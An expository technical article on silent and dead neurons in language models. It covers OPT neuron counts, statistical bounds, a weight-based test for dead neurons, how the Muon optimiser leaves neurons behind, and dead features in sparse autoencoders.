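In some early layers of OPT-66B, over 70% of neurons had not activated after more than 20 million tokens, while practically all neurons in the second half of the network had. Voita and colleagues suggest that the silent neurons may be completely dead, so that no input can activate them, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test text. They do not choose between these explanations, but add that the second would further support their idea that early layers give many simple patterns a neuron of their own. If most of the silent neurons are dead, however, the 70% mostly reflects unused capacity, because a neuron that cannot activate represents no pattern.

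In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted silent neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, using questions, comments and reviews from five benchmark datasets. They counted a neuron in OPT as silent if its activation was exactly zero on all the text. For the other models, they counted a neuron as silent if the output of its activation function stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

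| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama 2 7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU causes the low counts in the last three rows. That may be right, but their threshold also treats SiLU and GELU differently. At a pre-activation of −2, GELU gives −0.05, which counts as silent, while SiLU gives −0.24, which counts as active. A strongly negative pre-activation counts as silent below about −1.5 with GELU, but only below about −3.5 with SiLU. Some of the gap between Phi-2 and Llama could therefore come from the threshold. In addition, the activation function's output in the gated models is only the gate, not the neuron's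 full value.

The study tested the effect of storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Rounding OPT's weights to 4 bits slightly changes every pre-activation, but the share of silent neurons in the first layer only rose from 23.35% to 23.43%. If many silent neurons had pre-activations just below zero, the rounding would probably have activated some of them. The small change therefore suggests that their pre-activations are further below zero, but the evidence is weak because newly active neurons could have offset others that fell silent.

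### What 20 million tokens can rule out

A neuron with density $p$ stays inactive through $N$ independent tokens with probability $(1-p)^N$. The largest density that is still compatible with seeing no activation, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 20 million tokens, the bound is 1.5 activations per 10 million tokens. Voita and colleagues put OPT's training data at 180 billion tokens, so a neuron at the bound would have activated about 27,000 times during training, often enough to learn a pattern.

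The bound applies to a single neuron, but a whole layer of silent neurons provides more information. If every neuron in a large group had a density exactly at the bound, 95% of them would have activated at least once. So a group in which most neurons are silent must have densities below the bound or contain many neurons that cannot activate.

The number of neurons that activated exactly once would help tell these possibilities apart. Let $\lambda$ be a neuron's expected number of activations in $N$ tokens. For a neuron that rarely activates, the probability of exactly one activation is about $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$. The probability of no activation in the first $N$ tokens and at least one in the next $N$ is about $e^{-\lambda}(1 - e^{-\lambda})$, which is never larger than $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ because $1 - e^{-\lambda} \le \lambda$. Doubling the dataset should therefore activate, on average,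 no more silent neurons than had activated once. If a layer had 25,000 silent neurons and 200 with a single activation, another 20 million similar tokens should activate at most about 200 of the 25,000. Voita and colleagues published average densities but not this count.

People who train sparse autoencoders already make a related measurement. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines a recovery rate, the share of features inactive throughout one stretch of training that activate in the next. Each stretch covers 10 to 50 million tokens, because checking only a single batch would wrongly mark many rare features as dead. The autoencoder's weights change between stretches, so a recovered feature may have been rare all along, or training may have repaired it. A language model's weights are fixed after training, so the same calculation on two sets of text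 would count only neurons that could already activate.

All of this assumes that tokens are independent, but Cetin and colleagues observed that neurons active in a text tend to keep activating within it. A neuron that responds to chess notation might activate hundreds of times in one article and not at all in the next thousand articles. After the first few hundred tokens of an article about gardening, the remaining tokens add little evidence about the chess neuron.

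In the worst case, only the number of texts matters. If the 20 million tokens came in texts of 2,048 tokens, the longest that OPT accepts, there would be about 9,800 texts and the bound would be $3/9{,}800$, or 0.03% of texts. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of the tokens in texts of a certain kind, and these make up 0.03% of the training data. Its density is then about 3 in a million, 20 times the bound for independent tokens, and it would have activated over 500,000 times in training. Yet a random sample of 9,800 texts has a 5% chance of containing none of that kind.

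A researcher can reduce this problem by taking short excerpts from many documents instead of whole documents. Excerpts don't help if the dataset leaves out a kind of text, because neither bound covers text that had no chance of being drawn. This is less of a concern for OPT, because Voita and colleagues included sources as different as court opinions and mathematics problems. More variety doesn't always change the result. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found in *Aurora* that, in two models trained with the Muon algorithm, over 99% of the neurons they classed as dead were the same on web text, code and mathematics.

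### A test that needs only the weights

A neuron's weights are sometimes enough to prove that it can never activate, which is impossible to prove by testing it on text, however much is used. The bound below is derived from the definition of LayerNorm and is not a published finding.

In most OPT models, LayerNorm processes the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer. It subtracts the mean of the stream's $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation. The result, $\hat{x}$, has entries that add up to zero and a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the text was. LayerNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned scale, $\gamma$, and adds a learned constant, $\beta$. For a neuron with input weights $k$ and bias $b$, the pre-activation is

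$$z = k \cdot (\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (\gamma \odot k)\cdot \hat{x} + k\cdot\beta + b$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

$$z \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert \gamma \odot k \rVert + k\cdot\beta + b$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the neuron can never activate on any text.

The bound becomes exact if we subtract the mean from the entries of $\gamma \odot k$, which doesn't change the dot product because the entries of $\hat{x}$ add up to zero. If $u$ is the result, the highest possible pre-activation is $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert u \rVert + k\cdot\beta + b$, ignoring the tiny constant that LayerNorm uses to avoid dividing by zero. The neuron reaches this maximum when $\hat{x}$ points in the same direction as $u$. If the maximum is positive, some residual stream would activate the neuron, though perhaps no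 text produces that stream.

Suppose a stream has four entries, every entry of $\gamma$ is 1, every entry of $\beta$ is 0, $k = (1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $b = -2.5$. The length of $k$ is 1.41, so the simple bound is $2 \times 1.41 - 2.5 = 0.33$, which is positive and so does not rule out activation. Subtracting the mean of $k$, 0.5, from each entry gives $u = (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, which has length 1. The exact maximum is $2 \times 1 - 2.5 = -0.5$, so the neuron is dead. If the bias were −1.5, the stream (1, −1, 1, −1) would activate it.

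In a large model, the test will miss many neurons that are dead in practice. OPT-66B has a stream of 9,216 entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 96, and the test proves that a neuron can never activate only if its constant terms, $k\cdot\beta + b$, are below $-96\,\lVert u \rVert$. If $\hat{x}$ pointed in random directions, its dot product with $u$ would roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\lVert u \rVert$, and a neuron with constant terms below about $-5.1\,\lVert u \rVert$ would have a density below 1.5 in 10 million. Streams from real text don't point in random directions, so 5.1 is only a rough guide, but the test could miss neurons between these two values even if they never activate on any text.

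For some models, such as Llama, the test can't rule out that a neuron activates. Llama's normalisation rescales the stream without subtracting the mean or adding a constant, and its feed-forward layers have no biases, so the highest possible gate input is $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert \gamma \odot g \rVert$, where $g$ is the gate's weight vector. This is positive unless all the weights are zero, because reversing a stream vector that makes the gate input negative makes it positive.

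A more precise proof would consider only streams that real inputs produce. Engineers have worked out how to do this for smaller networks. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls a ReLU neuron stably inactive if it outputs zero for every valid input. To test a neuron, it uses the equations of all earlier layers in an optimisation problem that finds the neuron's highest pre-activation over all valid inputs. If that value is zero or less, the neuron is stably inactive. Valid inputs are easy to describe for an image classifier, since each pixel lies between 0 and 1. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes stably inactive neurons without changing the network's outputs.

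The method relies on networks whose output is a piecewise linear function of the input. Attention and LayerNorm are not piecewise linear, and the valid inputs of a language model are sequences of tokens instead of ranges of numbers. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, there are about $6 \times 10^{47}$ possible ten-token sequences.

### A transformer tested on every possible input

Ren and Liu (2025) avoided this problem in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* by using a tiny language. It has five characters, and every text is five characters long, so there are only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ texts. They trained small ReLU transformers on this language and ran each model on every possible text, which gave 15,625 token positions.

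In the largest model, which has a residual stream of length 64, nearly 10% of neurons were never active. More than another 25% were active on at most 5% of positions. For these models, a neuron that never activates on the dataset cannot activate on any valid input, so no confidence bound is necessary.

Ren and Liu generated the training texts by a rule that allowed only two next characters after each beginning, so only $5 \times 2^4 = 80$ of the 3,125 texts in the test could occur in training. A neuron that activated only on one of the other 3,045 would have been inactive on any amount of training text but active in the full test.

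A token count can also overstate how varied a dataset is, as it does for these 15,625 positions. A decoder's activations at one position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so all texts that begin with the same three characters produce the same activations at the third character. There are at most $5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3{,}125 = 3{,}905$ different beginnings, so at least three-quarters of the positions repeat an earlier calculation.

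The experiment shows that ordinary training can leave a transformer with neurons that no valid input activates, so complete death is a plausible explanation of the OPT result. It provides little evidence about what share of OPT's inactive neurons are dead, because its language has only 80 permitted texts and no rare words or unusual topics. The model was therefore very unlikely to have neurons that activate only on rare inputs, which is the alternative explanation for OPT.

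### Neurons that activate only at certain positions

While examining silent neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues found some that activated only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. If such a neuron is active at the first three of every 2,048 positions, its density is 0.15%, and it would activate about 29,000 times in 20 million tokens. But if a researcher discarded the first ten positions of every text, the neuron would look dead no matter how much text they added.

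The marker that opens every text causes a similar problem. It accounts for most activations of many neurons in OPT, and Voita and colleagues excluded it when they searched for neurons that detect particular words. A neuron that activates only on this marker isn't silent, but reading examples doesn't reveal what it does, because the marker is the same in every text.

To find neurons that depend on position, they calculated the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, which measures how much one reveals about the other. With $f_t$ for the neuron's density at position $t$, $f$ for its overall density, and $T = 2{,}048$, it is

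$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if $I$ was above 0.05. Some of these neurons switch on and off several times over the text, while others are active only before or only after a certain position. Neurons that switch repeatedly are the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models have none. In a 125M model that the researchers trained themselves, these neurons were present at 300,000 training steps but not at 150,000. Another model, trained without position information, also developed positional neurons, but none that switch repeatedly.

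The threshold of 0.05 excludes the most extreme cases, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about whether the neuron is active, and that uncertainty is small for a neuron that is almost never active. A neuron active at exactly the first three positions has $I = 0.011$ with natural logarithms, even though position completely determines its activity. It would need to be active at the first 18 positions to reach the threshold. The published counts of positional neurons may therefore omit some of the neurons that prompted the search.

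Some neurons activate only after a certain position in a text, so they never activate on a dataset of shorter texts. Singh and Sajjad found that 0.14% of the last-layer neurons in OPT-6.7B never activated on their test texts. Some of these may be neurons that activate only at later positions, because most of the texts were short questions and comments.

### Why T5 and one OPT model have no silent neurons

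By contrast, Li and colleagues found no silent neurons in the first encoder layer of T5-Base. Their sample of 409,600 tokens was about 49 times smaller than the one for OPT. This strengthens the contrast, because adding text can only reduce the number of silent neurons, so a small sample overstates it.

If 70% of the neurons in the T5 layer had densities at the OPT bound of 1.5 in 10 million, each of those neurons would have a 6% chance of activating at least once in 409,600 tokens. About 94% of them, or 2,000 neurons, would never have activated in the T5 sample, but Li and colleagues found no such neurons.

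The weight-based test suggests one possible reason. T5's feed-forward layers have no biases, and its normalisation adds no constant, so the maximum possible pre-activation of a T5 neuron is always positive, as in Llama. OPT has biases and a normalisation constant, and either can keep a neuron's pre-activation below zero on every input. No one appears to have tested this explanation, and it can't be complete, because a T5 neuron could still be inactive on all real text. If one coordinate of the residual stream is nearly the same on every token, a weight on that coordinate works like a bias.

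The 350M OPT model is also evidence against this explanation, since it has biases but no silent neurons. Unusually, it applies LayerNorm after the attention and feed-forward steps. The weight-based bound keeps the same form, because LayerNorm is still the last operation before the feed-forward layer and the neurons still receive a normalised vector. However, the 350M model also uses this normalised vector as its residual stream, whereas the other models keep adding to a stream that they never rescale. It is unclear how this difference would prevent the model from having silent neurons.

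Voita and colleagues ran the 350M OPT model on the same data as the other OPT models, and every neuron activated. This makes it less likely that the other models' neurons are silent purely because the data lacks the text that would activate them. Those neurons could still detect rare patterns if the 350M model lets rare patterns share neurons with common ones. Consistent with this, its neurons respond to a wider range of tokens than those of the other OPT models.

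### Removing neurons and searching for inputs that activate them

Removing a neuron is the usual way to find out whether it has an effect. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this by setting the activations of selected neurons to zero and leaving all others unchanged. Removing a silent ReLU neuron this way does not change the model's outputs on the dataset, because the neuron's activation was already zero on every token. Any harm from the removal could be detected only by testing the model on other text.

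Removing neurons is more informative when they do activate, but a small effect doesn't show that they have no function, since the remaining neurons may compensate for them. For example, in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off a random 15% of neurons had a minimal impact on performance. Switching off groups that tend to work together, which made up less than 2% of neurons, caused varying amounts of damage, and in some cases a few dozen neurons were enough to seriously impair the model.

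Average error also hides the effects of rarely active neurons. If a neuron is active on one token in a million, and removing it raises the prediction error on that token by 5, the average error rises by 0.000005. No benchmark would detect this, although the neuron has a large effect where it is active. A fair test compares predictions only on the tokens that activate the neuron, so it cannot be run on a neuron that never activates on the dataset.

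It takes less computation to calculate the length of the vector a neuron adds to its layer's output, as Zhang and colleagues did to set their threshold. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) calculates this length over a whole text. If the length is zero, the neuron had no effect on that text. A positive length is harder to interpret, because other neurons may cancel the contribution and it may not affect later layers.

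To show that a silent neuron activates rarely rather than never, someone would have to find a text that activates it. No study seems to have tried this for OPT's silent neurons. A first step would be to record each neuron's highest pre-activation on the dataset. Voita and colleagues used only whether a neuron was active, so their data don't distinguish a neuron that came within 0.01 of activating from one whose pre-activation never rose above −20. A search could then start from the texts with the highest pre-activations, replace one token at a time, and keep the changes that raise the pre-activation further. It would have to use the pre-activation because the neuron's output stays at zero until the neuron activates, so the output can't show which changes bring it closer.

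A text found in this way would prove that the neuron can activate, even if the text were a meaningless string of tokens that nobody would write. Such a string wouldn't show that the neuron has a use on ordinary text. If the search failed, the neuron could still be alive, because there are far too many possible texts to try them all.

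## How neurons stop working during training

A ReLU neuron with random weights is typically active on about half of all tokens, so a neuron that never activates on any text has usually stopped working during training. Researchers have long known about one cause, often called the dying ReLU problem. In 2026, Dewulf and colleagues described another, which also affects gated neurons and depends on the algorithm that updates the weights.

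### ReLU neurons without a gradient

Let a ReLU neuron have pre-activation $z_t = k \cdot x_t + b$ on token $t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on that token. Over a batch of tokens, the gradients for the neuron's input weights and output vector are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = \sum_{t:\, z_t > 0} (\delta_t \cdot v)\, x_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \sum_{t:\, z_t > 0} z_t\, \delta_t$$

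Both sums include only tokens on which the neuron is active. If there are none, both gradients are zero, and so is the gradient for the bias.

A single large update can put a neuron in this state. Suppose the training text has three tokens, with inputs (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1), and the neuron has input weights (0.2, 0.1) and no bias. Its pre-activations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. An update on the first token then subtracts half of that token's input from the weights, which leaves weights of (−0.8, −0.4) and pre-activations of −2, −1.6 and −1.2. All three are negative, so none of the tokens gives the neuron a gradient any more. Most of the drop came from the first weight. The first coordinate is 2 on every token, so lowering its weight by 1 lowered all three pre-activations by 2.

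A neuron that activates rarely does not get stuck in the same way. Dewulf and colleagues use batches of 4 million tokens in their experiments. At that size, a neuron that activates on one in 10 million tokens still gets a gradient from about a third of the batches.

Earlier layers can revive a silent neuron, because they produce its input and keep learning from the gradients of other neurons. If they changed the third token's input in the example from (2, −1) to (−0.5, −1), the neuron's pre-activation would rise to 0.8. This would happen only by accident, because a silent neuron passes back no gradient that would steer the earlier layers toward inputs that activate it. Revival is probably less likely late in training, when the learning rate is usually low and the inputs change slowly.

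Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The gradient counteracts this in a working neuron but not in a silent one, so the silent neuron's weights keep shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, they lose 0.003% per step and fall to a thousandth of their original size after about 230,000 steps. This could explain the near-zero input weights that *Stochastic activations* reported in its ReLU model, although that paper does not trace how the weights became so small.

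### Why a non-zero slope is not enough

The slopes of GELU and SiLU are almost never exactly zero, so a neuron with a negative pre-activation on every token still gets some gradient. This made them look like a remedy for dead neurons, but the size of that gradient depends on how negative the pre-activation is.

| Pre-activation | Slope of ReLU | Slope of GELU | Slope of SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.928 |
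| −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000007 | −0.027 |

At an input of −5, a ReLU neuron gets no gradient and a GELU neuron gets almost none, while a SiLU neuron still gets about 3% of the gradient it would get at an input of 1. This may partly explain why Singh and Sajjad counted far more silent neurons in Phi-2, which uses GELU, than in models with SiLU.

Gradient descent can push an inactive neuron further from activity. When the input to SiLU is below about −1.28, the output rises as the input falls, so if a larger output would reduce the loss, gradient descent lowers the input further.

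For a gated neuron, the slope is only one factor among several. With gate weights $g$, linear weights $u$ and output vector $v$, the gradients on one token are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = (\delta \cdot v)(u \cdot x)\,\text{SiLU}'(g \cdot x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (\delta \cdot v)\,\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)\,\delta$$

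If a gated neuron's linear term and output vector are both a tenth of their usual size, the gradient for its gate weights is a hundredth of its usual size, and the gradients for its linear weights and output vector are each a tenth. A gated neuron with little influence on the output therefore gets small gradients even when its gate value is large.

Whether such a neuron can catch up depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Muon, an optimiser Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, does not do this. Dewulf and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as large language models that use Muon.

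### How Muon leaves some neurons behind

Muon updates a whole weight matrix at a time. In a feed-forward layer, each matrix of gate or linear weights has one row per neuron. Muon keeps a running average of the gradients in a matrix $M$ of the same shape and takes its singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. This expresses $M$ as a sum of separate patterns of change, with their strengths in $\Sigma$. A few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon sets every strength to one and uses $UV^\top$ as the direction of the update, so weak patterns change the weights as much as strong ones.

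Here is the result for a layer with three neurons and two inputs.

| Neuron | Row of $M$ | Row of the update | Row leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.995) | 0.99 |
| 3 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.0995) | 0.01 |

In this example, Muon equalises the size of updates across patterns, but not across neurons within a pattern. Neuron 1's gradient is four times as large as neuron 2's, but their updates are almost equal because they belong to different patterns. Neurons 2 and 3 belong to the same pattern, so neuron 3, whose gradient is a tenth as large as neuron 2's, also gets an update a tenth as large.

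Row leverage is the squared length of a neuron's row in $UV^\top$. In a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is larger, the leverages normally add up to $n$, so the average is $n/m$. In the example, the average is 2/3, and neuron 3 has only 1.5% of it. Dewulf and colleagues prove that if a row of $M$ has length at most $\epsilon$, and the weakest pattern in $M$ has strength $\sigma_n$, then

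$$\text{leverage} \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{\sigma_n^2}$$

For neuron 3, the bound is $0.01/1.01 = 0.0099$, which equals its leverage. A neuron with a small gradient must therefore get a small update, unless the weakest pattern is also very weak.

This can only happen in tall matrices, which have more rows than columns. In a square or wide matrix, every row of $UV^\top$ normally has length one, so every neuron gets an update of the same size. The gate and linear matrices in ordinary feed-forward layers are tall because these layers have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

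This creates a feedback loop. A neuron with a small gradient gets small updates to its gate and linear weights, so it still contributes little to the output. Dewulf and colleagues suggest that its output vector then gets small gradients and updates too. The weak output vector and small linear term keep the next gradient small, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

In models that Dewulf and colleagues trained with Muon, leverages formed two separate groups, one near the average and one near zero. The distribution hardly changed after an unstable period early in training. The pattern was broadly the same with SwiGLU and squared ReLU. In the squared-ReLU model, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and never recovered.

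An intervention by Dewulf and colleagues gives better evidence of the cause than these correlations do. They rescaled the rows of Muon's update to the same length, but only in tall matrices. In their 340-million-parameter model, the group near zero disappeared and the validation loss fell from 2.591 to 2.561. Rescaling can't help a neuron whose gradient is exactly zero, because a row of zeros stays zero at any scale. In the squared-ReLU model, it therefore probably worked by keeping neurons from falling behind rather than by reviving dead ones. The experiment doesn't explain why certain neurons have small gradients in the first place. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the share of dead neurons depends strongly on model size and the scale of the initial weights.

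### Dead neurons in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead neurons in two models that other organisations had trained with Muon and released. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and gated neurons with GELU. Laguna-XS.2 has 33.4 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on each token. Its first feed-forward layer is an ordinary one with 8,192 neurons, and all its later feed-forward layers consist of experts.

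For Rnj-1, they kept the weights fixed, ran text through the model for 1,000 steps and accumulated the gradients that training would have used. They classed a neuron as dead on a dataset if it met three conditions:

- Its leverage in the gate matrix was below 1% of the average.
- Its leverage in the linear matrix was below 1% of the average.
- The root mean square of its activations, over the latest 100 steps, was below 5% of the layer's median.

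They chose these thresholds because they picked out the dead neurons in their own models.

| Dataset | Dead neurons in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead neurons in Laguna-XS.2's first layer (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (web pages) | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| Nemotron-CC v2 (web pages) | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code (computer code) | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math (mathematics) | 5,627 | 2,338 |

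About 1.1% of all neurons in Rnj-1 are dead by this definition. Most of the dead neurons are in the early layers, where they make up a large share of the neurons. In each layer after layer ten, fewer than 0.1% are dead. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28.5% of the first layer's neurons are dead.

Almost exactly the same neurons are dead on every dataset. For Rnj-1, the paper gives the overlap as 99.7% in one place and 99.8% in another. Its counts and rounded percentages imply that 5,620 to 5,623 neurons were dead on all four datasets, which is 99.8% of the 5,633 dead neurons found on FineWeb-Edu and 99.9% of those found on each of the others. The 99.7% figure would be correct as a share of the neurons dead on at least one dataset, but the paper doesn't define it that way.

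These neurons may still activate, so the claim is closest to saying that they have no appreciable effect. The claim is indirect, since the criteria measure activity and gradients rather than the effect of removing the neurons. The condition on the gate matrix helps because a neuron can't meet it through scaling alone. Shifting scale between a neuron's linear weights and its output vector changes the size of its activations but not the gradient for its gate weights.

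The criteria could also misclassify rarely active neurons as dead. Suppose the median neuron is active on 10% of tokens, and another neuron has values of the same size when active but is active on fewer than one token in 4,000, with values near zero otherwise. The root mean square of its activations is then below 5% of the median. Its leverage is probably low too, because few tokens contribute to its gradient. This is a real possibility in early layers, where Voita and colleagues also found neurons that detect single words.

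The overlap between datasets is good evidence that few of the 5,620 neurons seemed inactive only because the text lacked what they respond to. A neuron that responds to a word or a topic should be more active on some kinds of text than on others, so if many of the 5,620 were like this, some should have crossed the threshold on code or mathematics. A neuron that responds only to a rare pattern missing from all four datasets would still seem inactive.

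Dewulf and colleagues present this part of their work as preliminary. They knew of no model trained with Muon whose training data was public, so they used other text, and they could measure gradients only after training. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell a dead neuron from one that has learned a stable feature and stopped changing. In later layers of Rnj-1, a noticeable share of neurons had low leverage but large activations, and the activity condition excludes these from the count.

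The experts in Laguna-XS.2 are a test of this explanation. Each has fewer neurons than the residual stream has entries, so its gate and linear matrices are wide and Muon should update all its neurons equally. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the experts they inspected. However, depth could explain part of the difference between the experts and the model's only ordinary layer, because that layer is the first one and Rnj-1's dead neurons are also mostly in early layers.

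Neither model has a counterpart trained with Adam and tested by the same criteria, so it is unclear how many of the dead neurons are due to Muon. Muon cannot be the only cause of silent neurons, because OPT has them and dates from 2022, before Muon. The dying ReLU problem is a more natural explanation for those in OPT.

### Does preventing neuron death improve a model?

Dewulf and colleagues propose a competing optimiser, Aurora, so they have a stake in the answer. Muon is designed to give all patterns the same strength, but simply rescaling the rows can make the patterns unequal. In the three-neuron example, stretching neuron 3's row to match neuron 2's would make the pattern they share stronger than neuron 1's. Aurora alternates between equalising the rows and equalising the patterns until the rows approximately match each other and so do the patterns. With eight GPUs, this slowed training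 by less than 3%.

At 1.1 billion parameters, Aurora scored an average of 57.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.0 for Muon. Nearly all of the difference comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which Aurora scored 38.8 and Muon 29.7. Their averages on the other seven are practically equal. The version with simple rescaling, which had eliminated dead neurons in the smaller model, averaged 55.5, slightly less than Muon. The dead neurons therefore don't seem to have lowered the model's scores much on these tests. However, Aurora's advantage in training loss grew as the layers became wider.

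Equalising rows may also slow training. In an independent analysis, *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, Zhang and Lin (2026) studied NorMuon, an earlier optimiser that rescales the rows of Muon's update using a running average of their sizes. They proved that in the worst case, the number of steps NorMuon needs grows in proportion to the number of rows, while the number Muon needs does not.

The proof uses a gradient with $m$ rows, one of which is $m$ times as long as each of the others. Equalising the row lengths reduces the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient to about $2/\sqrt{m}$. For a layer with 8,192 neurons, the cosine is about 0.02, so the update is nearly perpendicular to the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In an artificial problem with 512 unequal rows, Muon reduced the loss by a factor of about 500,000 and NorMuon by a factor of about 13,000.

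In language models, the result was the opposite. Zhang and Lin trained models with up to 6.44 billion parameters and reported test loss after the full training run for two sizes. NorMuon reached a lower loss than Muon at both (2.281 compared with 2.291 at 1.38 billion parameters, and 2.267 compared with 2.280 at 6.44 billion). In a shorter run, they also applied the rescaling to only parts of the 1.38-billion-parameter model.

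| Method | Test loss at 1.38 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Muon | 2.3587 |
| NorMuon on attention matrices only | 2.3572 |
| NorMuon on the neurons' input weights only | 2.3448 |
| NorMuon on the neurons' output vectors only | 2.3463 |
| NorMuon on all of these | 2.3442 |
| Aurora | 2.3435 |

The benefit comes almost entirely from the feed-forward layers, as Dewulf and colleagues' account predicts. Aurora and NorMuon reach nearly equal loss, so balancing the updates seems to matter more than how it is done. However, the lower loss may not come entirely from preventing neuron death, because balanced updates could also help neurons that would never have died. Zhang and Lin consider the gap between theory and practice unexplained.

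### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Many papers also use "dead" for features of a sparse autoencoder that never activate. The autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model it is meant to explain. Feature $j$ computes $w_j \cdot (x - b)$, adds its own constant, and replaces negative results with zero. In the common TopK design, only the $k$ largest values remain. The output vectors of the active features and the shared bias $b$ add up to an approximation of $x$. A feature that never activates gets no gradient on its input weights, like an inactive ReLU neuron.

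The model stays fixed while the autoencoder trains, so changes in earlier layers cannot reactivate a dead feature. Early work tried to reactivate these features directly. Bricken and colleagues (2023) periodically gave them new weights that pointed toward inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues (2024) added a term called AuxK to the training objective, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Templeton and colleagues (2024) instead rescaled the activations before training.

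These methods did not explain why autoencoders with the same settings have very different numbers of dead features on different models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the layer.

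They trace the difference to coordinates of $x$ that have a large and nearly constant value on every input. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. At the start of training, the biases are zero, and a feature's pre-activation is

$$w_j \cdot x = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate adds about −10 to the feature's pre-activation on every input, so the feature almost certainly never activates. With a weight of +0.01, it activates on nearly every input.

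Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the varying part follows a normal distribution, the probability that a feature starts out negative on all of $N$ test inputs is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. The formula gives 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$. It never exceeds 50%, because random weights are as likely to point toward $\mu$ as away from it. In a TopK autoencoder, features with positive pre-activations can also be dead, because the same few features have the largest values every time. If 64 of 8,192 features can be active at once, up to 99.2% may start out dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank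 correlation of 0.82 with deaths from negative pre-activations and 0.89 with deaths from the TopK rule.

A ReLU neuron inside a language model could go silent for the same reason if its input has a large constant part. But with random weights, the constant part silences at most half of the neurons, so it can't by itself explain why over 70% are silent in some layers of OPT-66B.

Training can revive some dead features. Those that the TopK rule leaves out return fairly quickly, as the dominant features shrink. A feature that is always negative can recover only when the shared bias $b$ moves toward $\mu$, which takes much longer when $\mu$ is large. On artificial data, $b$ had moved about 99% of the way to $\mu$ after 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5, but only 50–70% after 2 million steps for $\gamma$ of 30 or more. At that point, 75–90% of features were still dead. When Simon and colleagues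 held $b$ fixed, the features that had started out negative never recovered. AuxK helped mainly by keeping other features from becoming negative during training, and didn't make $b$ learn noticeably faster.

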